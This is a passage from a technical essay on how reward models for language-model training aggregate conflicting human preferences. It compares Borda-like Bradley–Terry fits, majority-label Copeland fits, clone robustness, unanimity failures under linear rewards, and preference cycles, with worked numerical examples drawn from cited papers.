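Noisy answers carry some information about intensity, since people make fewer mistakes when the utility gap is large, but not enough to recover average utilities. Procaccia and colleagues consider two annotators comparing two responses, each answering according to their own Bradley–Terry model. They show that for any algorithm, there are annotators for whom its scores are arbitrarily far from the average utilities, even with exact pooled win rates. The logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps, so someone with a gap of 10 and someone with a gap of 100 give practically the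 same answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile across people, where a response's percentile for one person is the share of the pool that the person values less, with ties counted as half. For a member of group 3, the utilities of 0, 0.10 and 1.00 for A, B and C become percentiles of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The gap in utility from B to C is nine times the gap from A to B, but the two gaps in percentile are equal.

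Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every annotator's utility for an alternative was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, half of the annotators had a utility of twice the number and the other half had 0, so the average was still the number itself. Average utility is therefore highest at 1. But an alternative at 1 wins only about 55% of its comparisons, while one just below 0.8 wins about 90%. Their fitted scores closely followed the win rates and differed from the averages.

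They also looked at a conflict between objectives in a dataset that Anthropic published, where annotators judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. Using prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, they measured how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for a model fitted to the helpfulness half and 3.7% for one fitted to the harmlessness half. A model fitted to both had a rate of 25.1%, which nobody had chosen as the right rate.

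### How the comparison pool can change the winner

In the example, B wins only because C is common enough in the pool. If a, b and c are the shares of A, B and C in the pool,

Borda score of A = 0.50a + 0.55b + 0.55c

Borda score of B = 0.45a + 0.50b + 0.80c

Since the shares add up to 1, B's lead over A is 0.30c − 0.05. B therefore outranks A only when C makes up more than one sixth of the pool, however the rest is divided between A and B. C loses to both A and B and cannot come first in any mix.

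C affects the contest between A and B because group 2 ranks it between them. With equal shares, B's lead in the summed win rates is the average number of places by which people rank B above A. Group 1 puts A one place above B, group 2 puts B two places above A, and group 3 puts B one place above A, so the lead is −0.55 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.15. If the developer removes C, everyone's preference between A and B stays the same, but group 2's two places shrink to one and the lead becomes −0.10, so A is now ahead.

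This is the Borda count's well-known violation of Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate it with five people choosing a colour. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue, so blue wins. Then green becomes available. The three who prefer blue rank green last, and the two who prefer red rank it second, ahead of blue. Red now has 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins, although three of the five people still like blue best. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a reason to abandon the standard method.

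When the pool is a sample of the model's own output, the weights in the Borda score depend on how often the model gives each response, and training changes those frequencies. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and the developer trains on the fitted scores with λ at 0.1. The ideal trained policy gives B about 89% of the time, A about 11% and C about 0.02%. If the developer then draws a new pool from this policy and fits a fresh reward model to the new comparisons alone, C's share is far below a sixth and A outranks B, even though the people and their opinions are the same.

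### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different ways. Suppose people are indifferent between paraphrases of a response and compare each paraphrase with other responses exactly as they compare the original. The table shows the Borda scores when the developer draws every distinct text equally often.

| Pool | Share of C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
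|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 33% | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.383 | B |
| A, B, C and four paraphrases of A | 14% | 0.514 | 0.507 | 0.421 | A |
| A, B, C and four paraphrases of B | 14% | 0.543 | 0.536 | 0.279 | A |
| A, B, C and four paraphrases of C | 71% | 0.543 | 0.707 | 0.450 | B |

Adding paraphrases of B makes B lose. They reduce the share of C, and C is the opponent against which B does well.

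Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones. Procaccia and colleagues define robustness to clones for reward models using a measure of distance between responses, such as the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives the two responses scores within δ of each other and changes no existing score by more than δ. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit is not robust in this sense.

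The proposed remedy is a weighted loss. Each response y in the pool gets a weight w(y), the probability that it is the nearest pool response to a point chosen at random from the space of all possible responses. Each comparison of y and z counts in proportion to w(y) · w(z), and the penalty on y's squared score is also weighted by w(y). Five versions of B that sit close together share the weight that a single B would have had, so adding four of them barely changes the rest of the fit.

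The weighted fit ranks responses by a Borda score in which w(y) replaces the response's share of the pool. The threshold in the example is still one-sixth, but it now applies to C's share of the response space. B wins if C's region covers a third of the space, and A wins if it covers a tenth, however many paraphrases the developer collects.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The space of responses must be bounded and have a positive volume, so that choosing a point at random makes sense. People's preferences must change gradually with the distance between responses. An embedding that places "take the tablets" close to "don't take the tablets" would violate this assumption, and the method would treat opposite advice as near-copies. Every part of the space counts in proportion to its volume, whether or not anyone would want a response from there. Halpern and colleagues say that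 the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with the task of specifying when responses count as close.

Procaccia and colleagues also compared standard and weighted scores on answers that language models had written to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators. They fitted neural networks to two datasets, one of which contained extra clones. The clones changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. This supports the theory, but one prompt with artificial annotators is weak evidence of how much clones distort reward models in use.

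### Overruling a unanimous preference

With unrestricted scores, the fit never reverses a preference that everyone shares. If everyone prefers x to y, then anyone who prefers y to a third response z also prefers x to z. So for every z, at least as many people prefer x to z as prefer y to z. Since everyone also prefers x to y, x has the higher Borda score.

A real reward model has to generalise, so it computes every score with one function with shared parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features and its score is a weighted sum of them. They assume that each annotator's ranking also comes from some weighted sum, and that the developer sees everyone's complete ranking. Even so, they prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of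 other convex losses, can score y above x when every annotator prefers x.

For example, in a variation on their construction, two thirds of people value a response at the sum of its two features, and the other third value it at the negative of the first feature.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to the larger group | Value to the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
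| K | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The groups disagree on every pair. The best fit puts a weight of about 0.47 on feature 1 and none on feature 2, which gives scores of 0.94, 0.47 and 0. We then add a near-copy of each response. All three copies are 0.01 lower on feature 1, and L's copy is also 0.02 higher on feature 2. Both groups value L's copy at 0.01 and L itself at 0, so everyone prefers the copy. But refitting to all six responses moves the weights only to about 0.46 and 0.02, so L's copy scores about −0.004 and ranks below L.

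Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the result in terms of a budget. When people disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction produces a large loss on the judgements that go the other way. Disagreement therefore limits the size of the weights, and this limit is the budget. The comparisons with most influence over how it is allocated are those between responses with very different features, and those whose feature differences point in a common direction. L and its copy differ so little that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

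More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree d in the features. In their construction, one group values only the first feature and the other only the second. There are d + 1 responses on each of d parallel lines, positioned so that their best possible scores equal minus the sum of the two features. One more response sits at the origin, with a score of 0. The only polynomial of degree d or less that matches all these scores is minus the sum of the features. So if the developer adds a response very slightly higher on both features than the one at the origin, everyone prefers the new response, but the fitted polynomial gives it a lower score. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, given suitable limits on the parameters.

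By these theorems, bad cases exist for each model, but they may be rare. The construction for polynomials of degree d needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 112 for degree 10. Developers also usually train the features along with the weights, which the theorems do not cover. As Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge, large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. They think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then be more helpful and less harmful than another and still get the lower reward.

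Choosing the comparisons carefully may help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a linear reward respects unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Ge and colleagues instead change how the ranking is built, filling it from the top. For each position, they consider the responses that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and choose the one that wins the most majority contests. This works if every annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features, and checking that requires complete rankings.

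Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy drop that assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026). They add an adjustment to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total adjustment that puts every unanimous pair in the right order by a margin η. They require the same for majority preferences, but leave some out where majorities form a cycle. A solution always exists, and for m responses the total never needs to exceed η · m²/4. If the smallest total is zero, a linear reward can meet all these requirements without adjustment. The paper also notes that Ge and colleagues' proof contains an incorrect parameter value, which can be corrected without losing the theorem.

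The adjustments exist only for responses in the data, so a developer can't use them to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second version of the method, which also penalises pairs that the linear part gets wrong and then discards the adjustments. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements on political questions. In that data, five people at a time ranked four statements. With 500 questions per trial, the ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 17.51% of the unanimous and majority preferences, and their method reversed 1.39%.

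Most of that difference comes from majority preferences, which Borda's rule can reverse even with unrestricted scores. For unanimous pairs alone, the figures were 2.24% and 0.44%. These better measure the harm from the linear restriction, and they suggest that the failure occurs but is fairly rare on this kind of data. The percentages measure agreement with the preferences used for fitting, so they don't show which reward would do better on new statements.

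### The case for Borda's rule

The usual argument for Borda is that it finds broadly acceptable responses. In the example, B is the first choice of 25% of people and the second choice of everyone else, while A is the last choice of 45% and C of 55%. If a model has to give everybody the same answer, there is some reason to choose one that nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring compromise over polarising responses, and report the standard complaint that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

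Acceptability here means only a good position in people's rankings. Members of group 3 rank B second, but its utility to them is 0.10, compared with 1.00 for C, so they would hardly call it an acceptable compromise.

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), the economist Eric Maskin argues that Arrow's Independence condition is too strong because it prevents a rule from responding to preference intensity. His weaker condition allows the collective ranking of x and y to depend on how many options each person places between them, as well as on which of the two each person prefers. He shows that Borda's rule is the only rule that satisfies this condition, Arrow's other conditions, equal treatment of voters and of options, and a few milder requirements.

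Under this condition, the earlier three-voter example seems a weaker objection to Borda. In that example, z overtook x although no voter changed the order of the two. However, the only voter who preferred x to z had moved from xyz to yxz, so y was no longer between x and z. If y's position is evidence of how strongly that voter preferred x to z, the support for x had weakened, and it was reasonable for z to overtake it.

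Counting the options in between is a crude measure of intensity, but ordinary comparisons provide no better one. It works best when the options are spread fairly evenly over the range of quality that people care about. There is no particular reason to expect this of a pool sampled from a language model. Group 3 places nothing between B and C because the pool happens to contain nothing there. Adding ten paraphrases of a mediocre answer would make the responses on either side of it seem ten places further apart. Maskin's argument therefore supports the standard fit only if the developer has chosen or weighted the pool so that the number of responses between two others gives some indication of how much people care about the difference.

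## Deciding each pair by majority

The fit to all comparisons puts B first, although 55% of people prefer A to B. A developer who objects to this can decide each pair separately by choosing the response that more people prefer. With only two responses, this is ordinary majority voting. People defend majority voting either as a fair way to settle a disagreement or as a reliable way to find a correct answer, and these defences hold under different conditions.

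### May's theorem and the jury theorem

The fairness defence rests on a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. Each person prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent, and a rule must return x, y or a tie. Majority rule is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: exchanging x and y in every vote exchanges them in the result.
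- Positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied, and someone changes their vote in x's favour while nobody moves the other way, x wins.

Anonymity means that only the numbers of votes for x and y can matter. If the numbers are equal, exchanging x and y leaves them unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. If x leads, we can reach that set of votes from a tied one by changing some votes in x's favour, so positive responsiveness makes x the winner.

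Each condition rules out something a developer might want to do. Counting an expert's vote twice violates anonymity. Keeping the current model's response unless two thirds of annotators prefer the new one violates neutrality. Treating a pair as tied unless two thirds agree violates positive responsiveness, because one extra vote often does not break the tie.

May's theorem covers only rules that take votes as their input. Average utility also treats people equally, but it chooses C over A even though 55% of the population prefers A. The theorem doesn't count against that choice, because average utility uses information that votes leave out.

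The other defence is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose one of two responses is correct, and each of an odd number of annotators picks it independently with the same probability p, which is above one half but below 1. A majority of three or more is then more likely to be right than a single annotator, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of annotators grows. If p is 80%, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. If p is below one half, adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem also doesn't apply when annotators share errors, because their choices are then not independent. If all the annotators skim two proofs and pick the longer one, adding more of them doesn't make the majority more accurate.

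May's argument doesn't assume that either side is wrong, so it applies when annotators disagree about values. The jury theorem applies when annotators are trying to answer the same factual question and make mistakes.

The two arguments can also support different rules. Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, picks x, and five annotators, who are each right 60% of the time, pick y. If x and y were equally likely to be correct before the votes, the first annotator's vote multiplies the odds on x by 9, and the other five votes together multiply the odds on y by about 7.6 (1.5⁵). A developer who wants the truth should therefore choose x, but one who wants to treat people equally should choose y.

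Annotators often have different values and also make mistakes. If 55% of people prefer x and everyone presses the wrong button 10% of the time, 54% of labels favour x, so collecting more labels helps identify the majority preference. But if supporters of x press the wrong button 20% of the time and supporters of y never do, only 44% of labels favour x, and collecting more labels would make the wrong result more certain.

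### Condorcet winners and Copeland scores

With three or more responses, a developer can hold a majority vote on every pair. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in these votes. Copeland's rule ranks responses by their Copeland score, which is the number of these votes each response wins.

In the example, A beats both B and C, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C, so the Copeland scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The sizes of the utilities don't matter, so A would still win both contests if group 3 valued C at 1,000 instead of 1.00.

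Pairwise majority consistency extends the idea from a winner to a whole ranking. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, a rule with this property must return that ranking, which here is A, B, C. Copeland's rule always satisfies this condition, because the top response in such a ranking beats all the others, the next beats all but one, and so on. Borda's rule does not, since it puts B above A in this example. When majorities form a cycle, no ranking can match them all, so the condition does not apply.

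Copeland's rule also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and every response that y beats, so x has at least one more win than y.

### Fitting scores to majority labels

A developer can apply Copeland's rule without changing the rest of the training procedure. They collect several labels for each pair, keep only the majority's choice, and fit the usual Bradley–Terry model to those choices. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments take the majority vote this way and discard the size of the majority as noise.

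Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that this small change replaces the Borda ranking with the Copeland ranking. Let M(y, z) be 1 if a majority prefers y to z and 0 otherwise. The loss is the same as before, with M in place of the share P, so at its minimum every response y satisfies

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ M(y, z)

where both sums run over y's opponents. The right-hand side is y's Copeland score. Subtracting the equation for y from the equation for x shows that the difference between their Copeland scores equals exp(r(x)) − exp(r(y)) multiplied by a positive number. The response with more majority wins therefore has the higher fitted score.

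The table compares this fit with the fit to all the labels.

| Response | Sum of win rates, all labels | Fitted score, all labels | Majority wins | Fitted score, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.63 | 2 | 3.52 |
| B | 1.25 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.76 |
| C | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the majority label turns both of A's 55% win rates into 100%. B's 80% against C also becomes 100%, but its 45% against A drops to zero, so B loses the lead it had from its large win over C.

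The result assumes that the developer compares every pair, gives every pair equal weight, has no tied votes and can give each response any score. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum. The loss has no minimum when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that wins every contest, because no finite score is best for that response. Xiao and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't cover the case in which a developer would most want to use the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the loss always has exactly one minimum if the usual penalty on squared scores is added. The scores still rank responses by majority wins with this penalty.

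The last column of the table uses a penalty with a weight μ of 0.1, and neighbouring scores are 1.76 apart. With μ at 0.01, they would be 3.39 apart. The gap depends on the choice of μ, not on how many people prefer one response to the other, so it is the same between A and B, where the vote was 55 to 45, as between B and C, where it was 80 to 20.

If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and λ is 0.1, the ideal trained policy gives A about 40 million times as often as B. In the earlier example of a single pair that split 55 to 45, the ratio was about seven.

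Majority labels remove one weakness of the Borda fit. If a ranking matches every majority and the penalty is small, the fit reproduces that ranking regardless of how often each pair appears, because no other order can bring the loss close to zero. So A stays first even if C makes up most of the comparison pool.

### One label per pair

It is unclear how many developers collect several labels per pair. Xiao and colleagues say that each comparison usually gets only one label, since a second would double the cost. They use this to explain why RLHF works well even though Borda's rule can reject a Condorcet winner. If every pair has exactly one label, that label is the majority label, so the standard fit ranks by Copeland score and is consistent with pairwise majorities.

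But each of those majorities is a single person's label. Suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each pair in the example. A wins both its contests with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%, and B wins both with probability 0.45 × 0.80, or 36%. C wins both 9% of the time, and the three labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. The theorem guarantees agreement with the labels the developer happened to collect, and those labels make B the Condorcet winner more often than A.

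If one person labels all three pairs, A comes first 55% of the time, because that is the chance that the labeller is in group 1. OpenAI collected some of its data in a similar way, asking each labeller to rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs from one person.

A reward model is also trained on many prompts. When opinion splits the same way across them, about 55% of single labels favour A over B and 80% favour B over C, as in a full vote, so the fitted model returns to the Borda ranking. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majority rule largely incidental. This agreement seems a weak explanation of RLHF's success, because it doesn't connect the model to what most people in the population prefer.

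### The leximax Copeland rule

Copeland's rule can produce rankings that a reward model with shared parameters cannot represent. Ge and colleagues examine this problem for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features. They show that a fit to majority labels returns the majority ranking whenever some weighted sum produces it. However, any rule for linear rewards that uses only the winner of each pair, including this fit, can reverse a unanimous preference. When no weighted sum matches all the majorities, the rule has to reverse at least one of them. It treats a 51 to 49 split the same as a unanimous preference, so it may reverse the unanimous one.

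Their solution, which they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, is the rule described earlier that fills a ranking from the top. For each place, a developer checks the remaining responses from most majority wins to fewest. The developer gives the place to the first response that some set of weights can put there without changing the places already filled or reversing a unanimous preference.

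Each check is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. It looks for weights under which r(x) ≥ r(y) + 1 whenever x has to rank above y. Requiring a gap of 1 doesn't rule out any ranking that some weights could produce, because multiplying those weights by a large enough number widens every positive gap to at least 1.

For example, suppose there are four responses and three groups of equal size. One group values only feature 1, another values only feature 2, and the third values each response at the negative of the sum of its features.

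| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to the last group | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 4 | −5 | 3 |
| F | −3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| G | −4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranking is E, F, G, H, and every contest splits two groups to one. E can come first, for instance with a weight of 1 on each feature, but F cannot then come second. F ranks above H only if the weight on feature 2 is more than three times the weight on feature 1, and above G only if the weight on feature 1 is more than twice the weight on feature 2. Both conditions can hold only if both weights are negative, which would put E below H. G can come second, so the rule places it there, followed by F and then H. The result is E, G, F, H, which reverses only the majority preference for F over G.

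Ge and colleagues prove four guarantees, assuming that each annotator's ranking comes from some weighted sum. The rule never reverses a unanimous preference. It returns the ranking that matches the majority on every pair if a weighted sum can produce that ranking. If more than half of people rank a response first, the rule ranks it first. A winning response still wins if it moves up in someone's ranking.

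None of these guarantees ensures that a Condorcet winner comes first. Suppose the same three groups compare responses with features (−1, −1), (−1, 2), (2, −1) and (0, 0). The response at (0, 0) beats each of the others by two groups to one. But for any weights, the scores of the other three add up to zero, so at least one of them scores zero or more, and the Condorcet winner, which scores zero, can never be strictly highest. This can happen only to a Condorcet winner that no annotator ranks first, because a weighted sum can produce every annotator's own ranking.

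The rule also lacks separability. Two sets of annotators may each produce the same ranking but produce a different one when a developer combines them. The Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with individual preferences, keeps this property when restricted to linear rewards, but the restricted rule can reverse a unanimous preference.

Filling every place takes up to m(m + 1)/2 linear programs for m responses. That is up to 45 programs for nine responses and about two million for 2,000, each with a constraint for every unanimous pair. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule returns nothing if no linear reward respects every unanimous preference, because no response can pass the check for first place. Their own adjustment method avoids this failure and needs only one linear program. The method took about five minutes for 2,000 responses, compared with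 about 50 minutes for the ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

The leximax rule needs only the direction of each majority and the list of unanimous pairs, not complete rankings, and a developer could estimate both from samples. The rule leaves the size of the gaps between scores largely open, since many sets of weights give the same ranking. Policy training depends on those gaps, so the developer would have to choose them on other grounds. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim that the rule would outperform existing methods.

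### What majority labels cost

Majority vote is a sensible way to choose between two responses, but recording only the winner discards information about how reliable that choice is, even if the jury theorem applies. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time, and the two responses were equally likely to be correct before the vote. A three-to-two majority is then right 80% of the time, while a five-to-nothing majority is right 99.9% of the time. A developer who keeps only the winner gives both results equal weight when training the reward model.

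If people disagree about values, a vote of 51 to 49 has the same effect on training as a vote of 99 to 1, although it leaves 49% of the population dissatisfied instead of 1%. Small changes in opinion can also have large effects. If 6% of people moved from group 1 to group 2, A would lose both its contests by 49 to 51 and fall from first place to last. In the fit to all labels, A would be second before and after the change.

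Close votes also need many labels. Suppose a developer asks five randomly chosen people to compare A with B, and each has a 55% chance of preferring A. The chance that at least three of them do is

10 × 0.55³ × 0.45² + 5 × 0.55⁴ × 0.45 + 0.55⁵ = 0.337 + 0.206 + 0.050 = 0.593

The majority of five labels therefore matches the true majority 59% of the time, compared with 55% for a single label. The table gives the same calculation for other splits.

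| Labels per pair | True split 51–49 | True split 55–45 | True split 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 80% |
| 5 | 52% | 59% | 94% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Labels needed for 95% | about 6,760 | about 270 | 7 |

A few labels are enough to identify the majority preference when most people agree, which is also when Borda's rule and majority rule are least likely to conflict. When opinion is closely divided, a majority label based on a few people is not much more reliable than a coin toss, but the fit treats it as certain.

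With few labels per pair, the method doesn't produce the Copeland ranking on average. Suppose a reward model learns from many prompts with the same three kinds of response and the same split of opinion, and five new people label each pair. A wins about 59% of the majority labels against each of B and C, while B wins 94% against C. Each response's win shares add up to 1.19 for A, 1.35 for B and 0.46 for C, so the reward model still ranks B first. A overtakes B only when each pair has at least 19 labels.

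Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more labellers and much more data. At 19 labels per pair, 190,000 labels cover 10,000 pairs. With one label per pair, the same number of labels would cover 190,000 pairs and train the reward model on a much wider range of prompts and responses.

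## When majority preferences form a cycle

In the main example, the three majority preferences fit a single ranking of A, then B, then C. In a different population that compares the same three responses, the majority preferences form a cycle.

| Share of people | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C |
| 35% | B, C, A |
| 25% | C, A, B |

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Majority margin |
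|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% (40 + 25) | 35% | 0.30 |
| B against C | 75% (40 + 35) | 25% | 0.50 |
| C against A | 60% (35 + 25) | 40% | 0.20 |

Everyone here has a consistent ranking. The cycle arises because a different pair of the three groups forms the majority in each vote.

Any two majorities of the same population share at least one person, so in a cycle someone belongs to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C. That person must rank the responses A, B, C. By the same reasoning, someone must rank them B, C, A and someone else C, A, B. A cycle over three responses therefore requires each response to be someone's last choice. Duncan Black's condition, described earlier, rules cycles out because nobody ranks the middle response on the line last. Cycles are thus unlikely if annotators disagree only about how long a reply should be, and more likely if they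 weigh several qualities differently.

### How each method breaks the cycle

| Method | Winner | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | three-way tie | one majority win each |
| Borda, and so the Bradley–Terry fit | B | summed win rates of 1.05 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.85 for C |
| Kemeny | A | fewest disagreements with people's rankings |
| Minimax | A | smallest worst defeat |
| Average utility | A, B or C | intensities that the rankings do not show |

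A reward model fitted to majority labels gives all three responses the same score, because each wins one of its two comparisons. The ideal trained policy then produces them in the same proportions as the reference policy.

If A, B and C are equally common in the comparison pool, the fit to all labels gives scores of 0.27 for A, 0.34 for B and 0 for C. It predicts that 52% of people prefer B to A and 57% prefer A to C, but in fact 65% prefer A to B and 60% prefer C to A. The resulting ranking of B, then A, then C contradicts two majorities, although any ranking must contradict at least one when the preferences form a cycle.

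The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the lowest total disagreement, which is the sum of the shares of people who disagree with the ranking on each pair. A, B, C has the lowest total of the six possible rankings, at 35 + 25 + 60 = 120 percentage points. The next lowest is B, C, A at 130, and the Borda ranking B, A, C scores 150. Minimax picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest. A loses to C by 0.20, B loses to A by 0.30 and C loses to B by 0.50, so A wins. A similar rule in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) discards the win with the smallest margin in every cycle. This removes C's win over A and leaves A undefeated.

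These three rules always agree on the winner of a three-response cycle with unequal margins, because each sets aside the narrowest majority, but they can disagree when there are more responses. Suppose three equal groups rank A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and 51% of each group put a fourth response, X, last while the other 49% put it first. X loses every contest, so Kemeny puts it last. Minimax picks X because it loses only by 49 to 51, whereas A, B and C each lose one contest by two to one. All three rules need the sizes of the majorities, so a developer who kept only majority labels couldn't use them.

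Average utility always produces an order, but people's rankings alone don't determine it. Suppose everyone's best response is worth 1 to them and their worst is worth 0. If everyone values their middle response at 0.5, the averages are 0.525 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.425 for C. If everyone values it at 0.1, A wins with 0.425. If the 35% group instead values C, its middle response, at 0.9 while the others stay at 0.1, C wins with 0.565. The majority votes are the same in all three cases.

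### Whether to hide a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no votes tie, a reward model can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities do not form a cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities form a ranking, and any scores that follow it agree with every majority. A cycle rules out such a ranking, so no scores can agree with them all. The theorem establishes only when suitable scores exist, and the standard fit may still not produce them, as in the main example, which has no cycle.

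There is a reasonable case for letting the reward model hide a cycle. A language model has to give some response, and in the cycle example every response loses to another by majority, so no choice could satisfy majority rule. Holding the votes one after another would not solve this, because whoever set the order could choose the winner. If the first vote is between A and B and the winner then faces C, C wins. If the first vote is between B and C, A wins, and if it is between C and A, B wins.

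Some apparent cycles are also accidents of sampling, which a method should smooth over. In the main example, the population has no cycle, but if five new people labelled each pair, their labels would still produce one 24% of the time.

The argument against using these scores is that nobody can tell from them that a cycle exists. Scores of 0.27, 0.34 and 0 could also come from a mildly divided population in which 52% prefer B to A. Someone who sees only the scores might conclude that a slim majority prefers B, when 65% of people prefer A to B. A developer who knew about the cycle could ask people how strongly they feel, or have the model choose its answer at random.

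Scores also shift the power to choose the winner from whoever orders the votes to whoever controls the comparison pool. In the cycle example, B comes first only if C makes up more than 30% of the pool and A less than half. C comes first if A makes up more than half and B less than 20%. A comes first if the pool is almost entirely B, C if it is almost entirely A, and B if it is almost entirely C. A developer who repeatedly draws new pools from the latest model could therefore end up moving from A to C to B and back to A.

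It seems defensible for a developer to settle the choice with a score, but not to discard the evidence of a cycle. The comparisons already contain the win rates, and keeping them takes almost no extra work.

### How likely cycles are in theory

The classical calculation assumes that each person independently picks one of the possible rankings at random, with equal probability. Voting theorists call this impartial culture. With three people and three responses, a cycle requires them to hold the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B between them, or the three reverse rankings. This happens in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. As the population grows, the three majority margins approach a joint normal distribution in which each pair of margins around the cycle has a correlation of −1/3. The probability of a cycle then approaches

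1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%

Impartial culture also makes every contest in a large population almost a tie, so these cycles have tiny margins. Another common assumption treats every way of dividing the population among the six rankings as equally likely. Under this assumption, *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the probability of a cycle in a large population as exactly 1/16, or 6.25%. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues found cycles for about 6% of possible divisions. Both assumptions are made for mathematical convenience and do not describe any particular group of annotators.

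Cycles become much more likely with more responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of at least three labellers and n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A simple argument shows where the exponential comes from. Three labellers under impartial culture have a 1 in 18 chance of producing a cycle on any three responses. If we divide 99 responses into 33 separate sets of three, the chance that at least one set contains a cycle is 1 − (17/18)³³, or 85%. With 300 responses it is 99.7%. The true probabilities are higher, because this calculation ignores all the other sets of three.

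The result also holds for the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeller builds a ranking from the top down by repeatedly choosing from the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. All labellers draw their rankings independently using the same weights, which must lie between two fixed positive limits. The constants depend on those limits and on the number of labellers.

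Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences is broader than their assumptions support. Under the Luce model, the chance that a person ranks x above y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of each weight as the score. A reward model could therefore match the whole population's win rates perfectly, and if the weights all differ, the population's majorities contain no cycle. The cycles in the theorem appear because a small panel of labellers is an imperfect sample. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, cycles become rare as the panel grows. The model doesn't include groups with opposing values, so the theorem doesn't show how often real disagreements between such groups produce cycles.

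There can be a Condorcet winner even when some responses form a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The fourth response is the clear winner under majority rule, and the cycle affects only the places below it.

Under the same assumptions, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists also falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows, but much more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls in proportion to 1/√n for three labellers, and at a rate closer to 1/n for larger odd-sized panels. With three labellers, a hundred times as many responses cuts the probability to roughly a tenth. A language model can write an enormous number of responses, but the absence of a winner matters more among the good ones. A cycle among three paraphrases, or among three answers that nobody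 would want, does no harm.

### Measured rates

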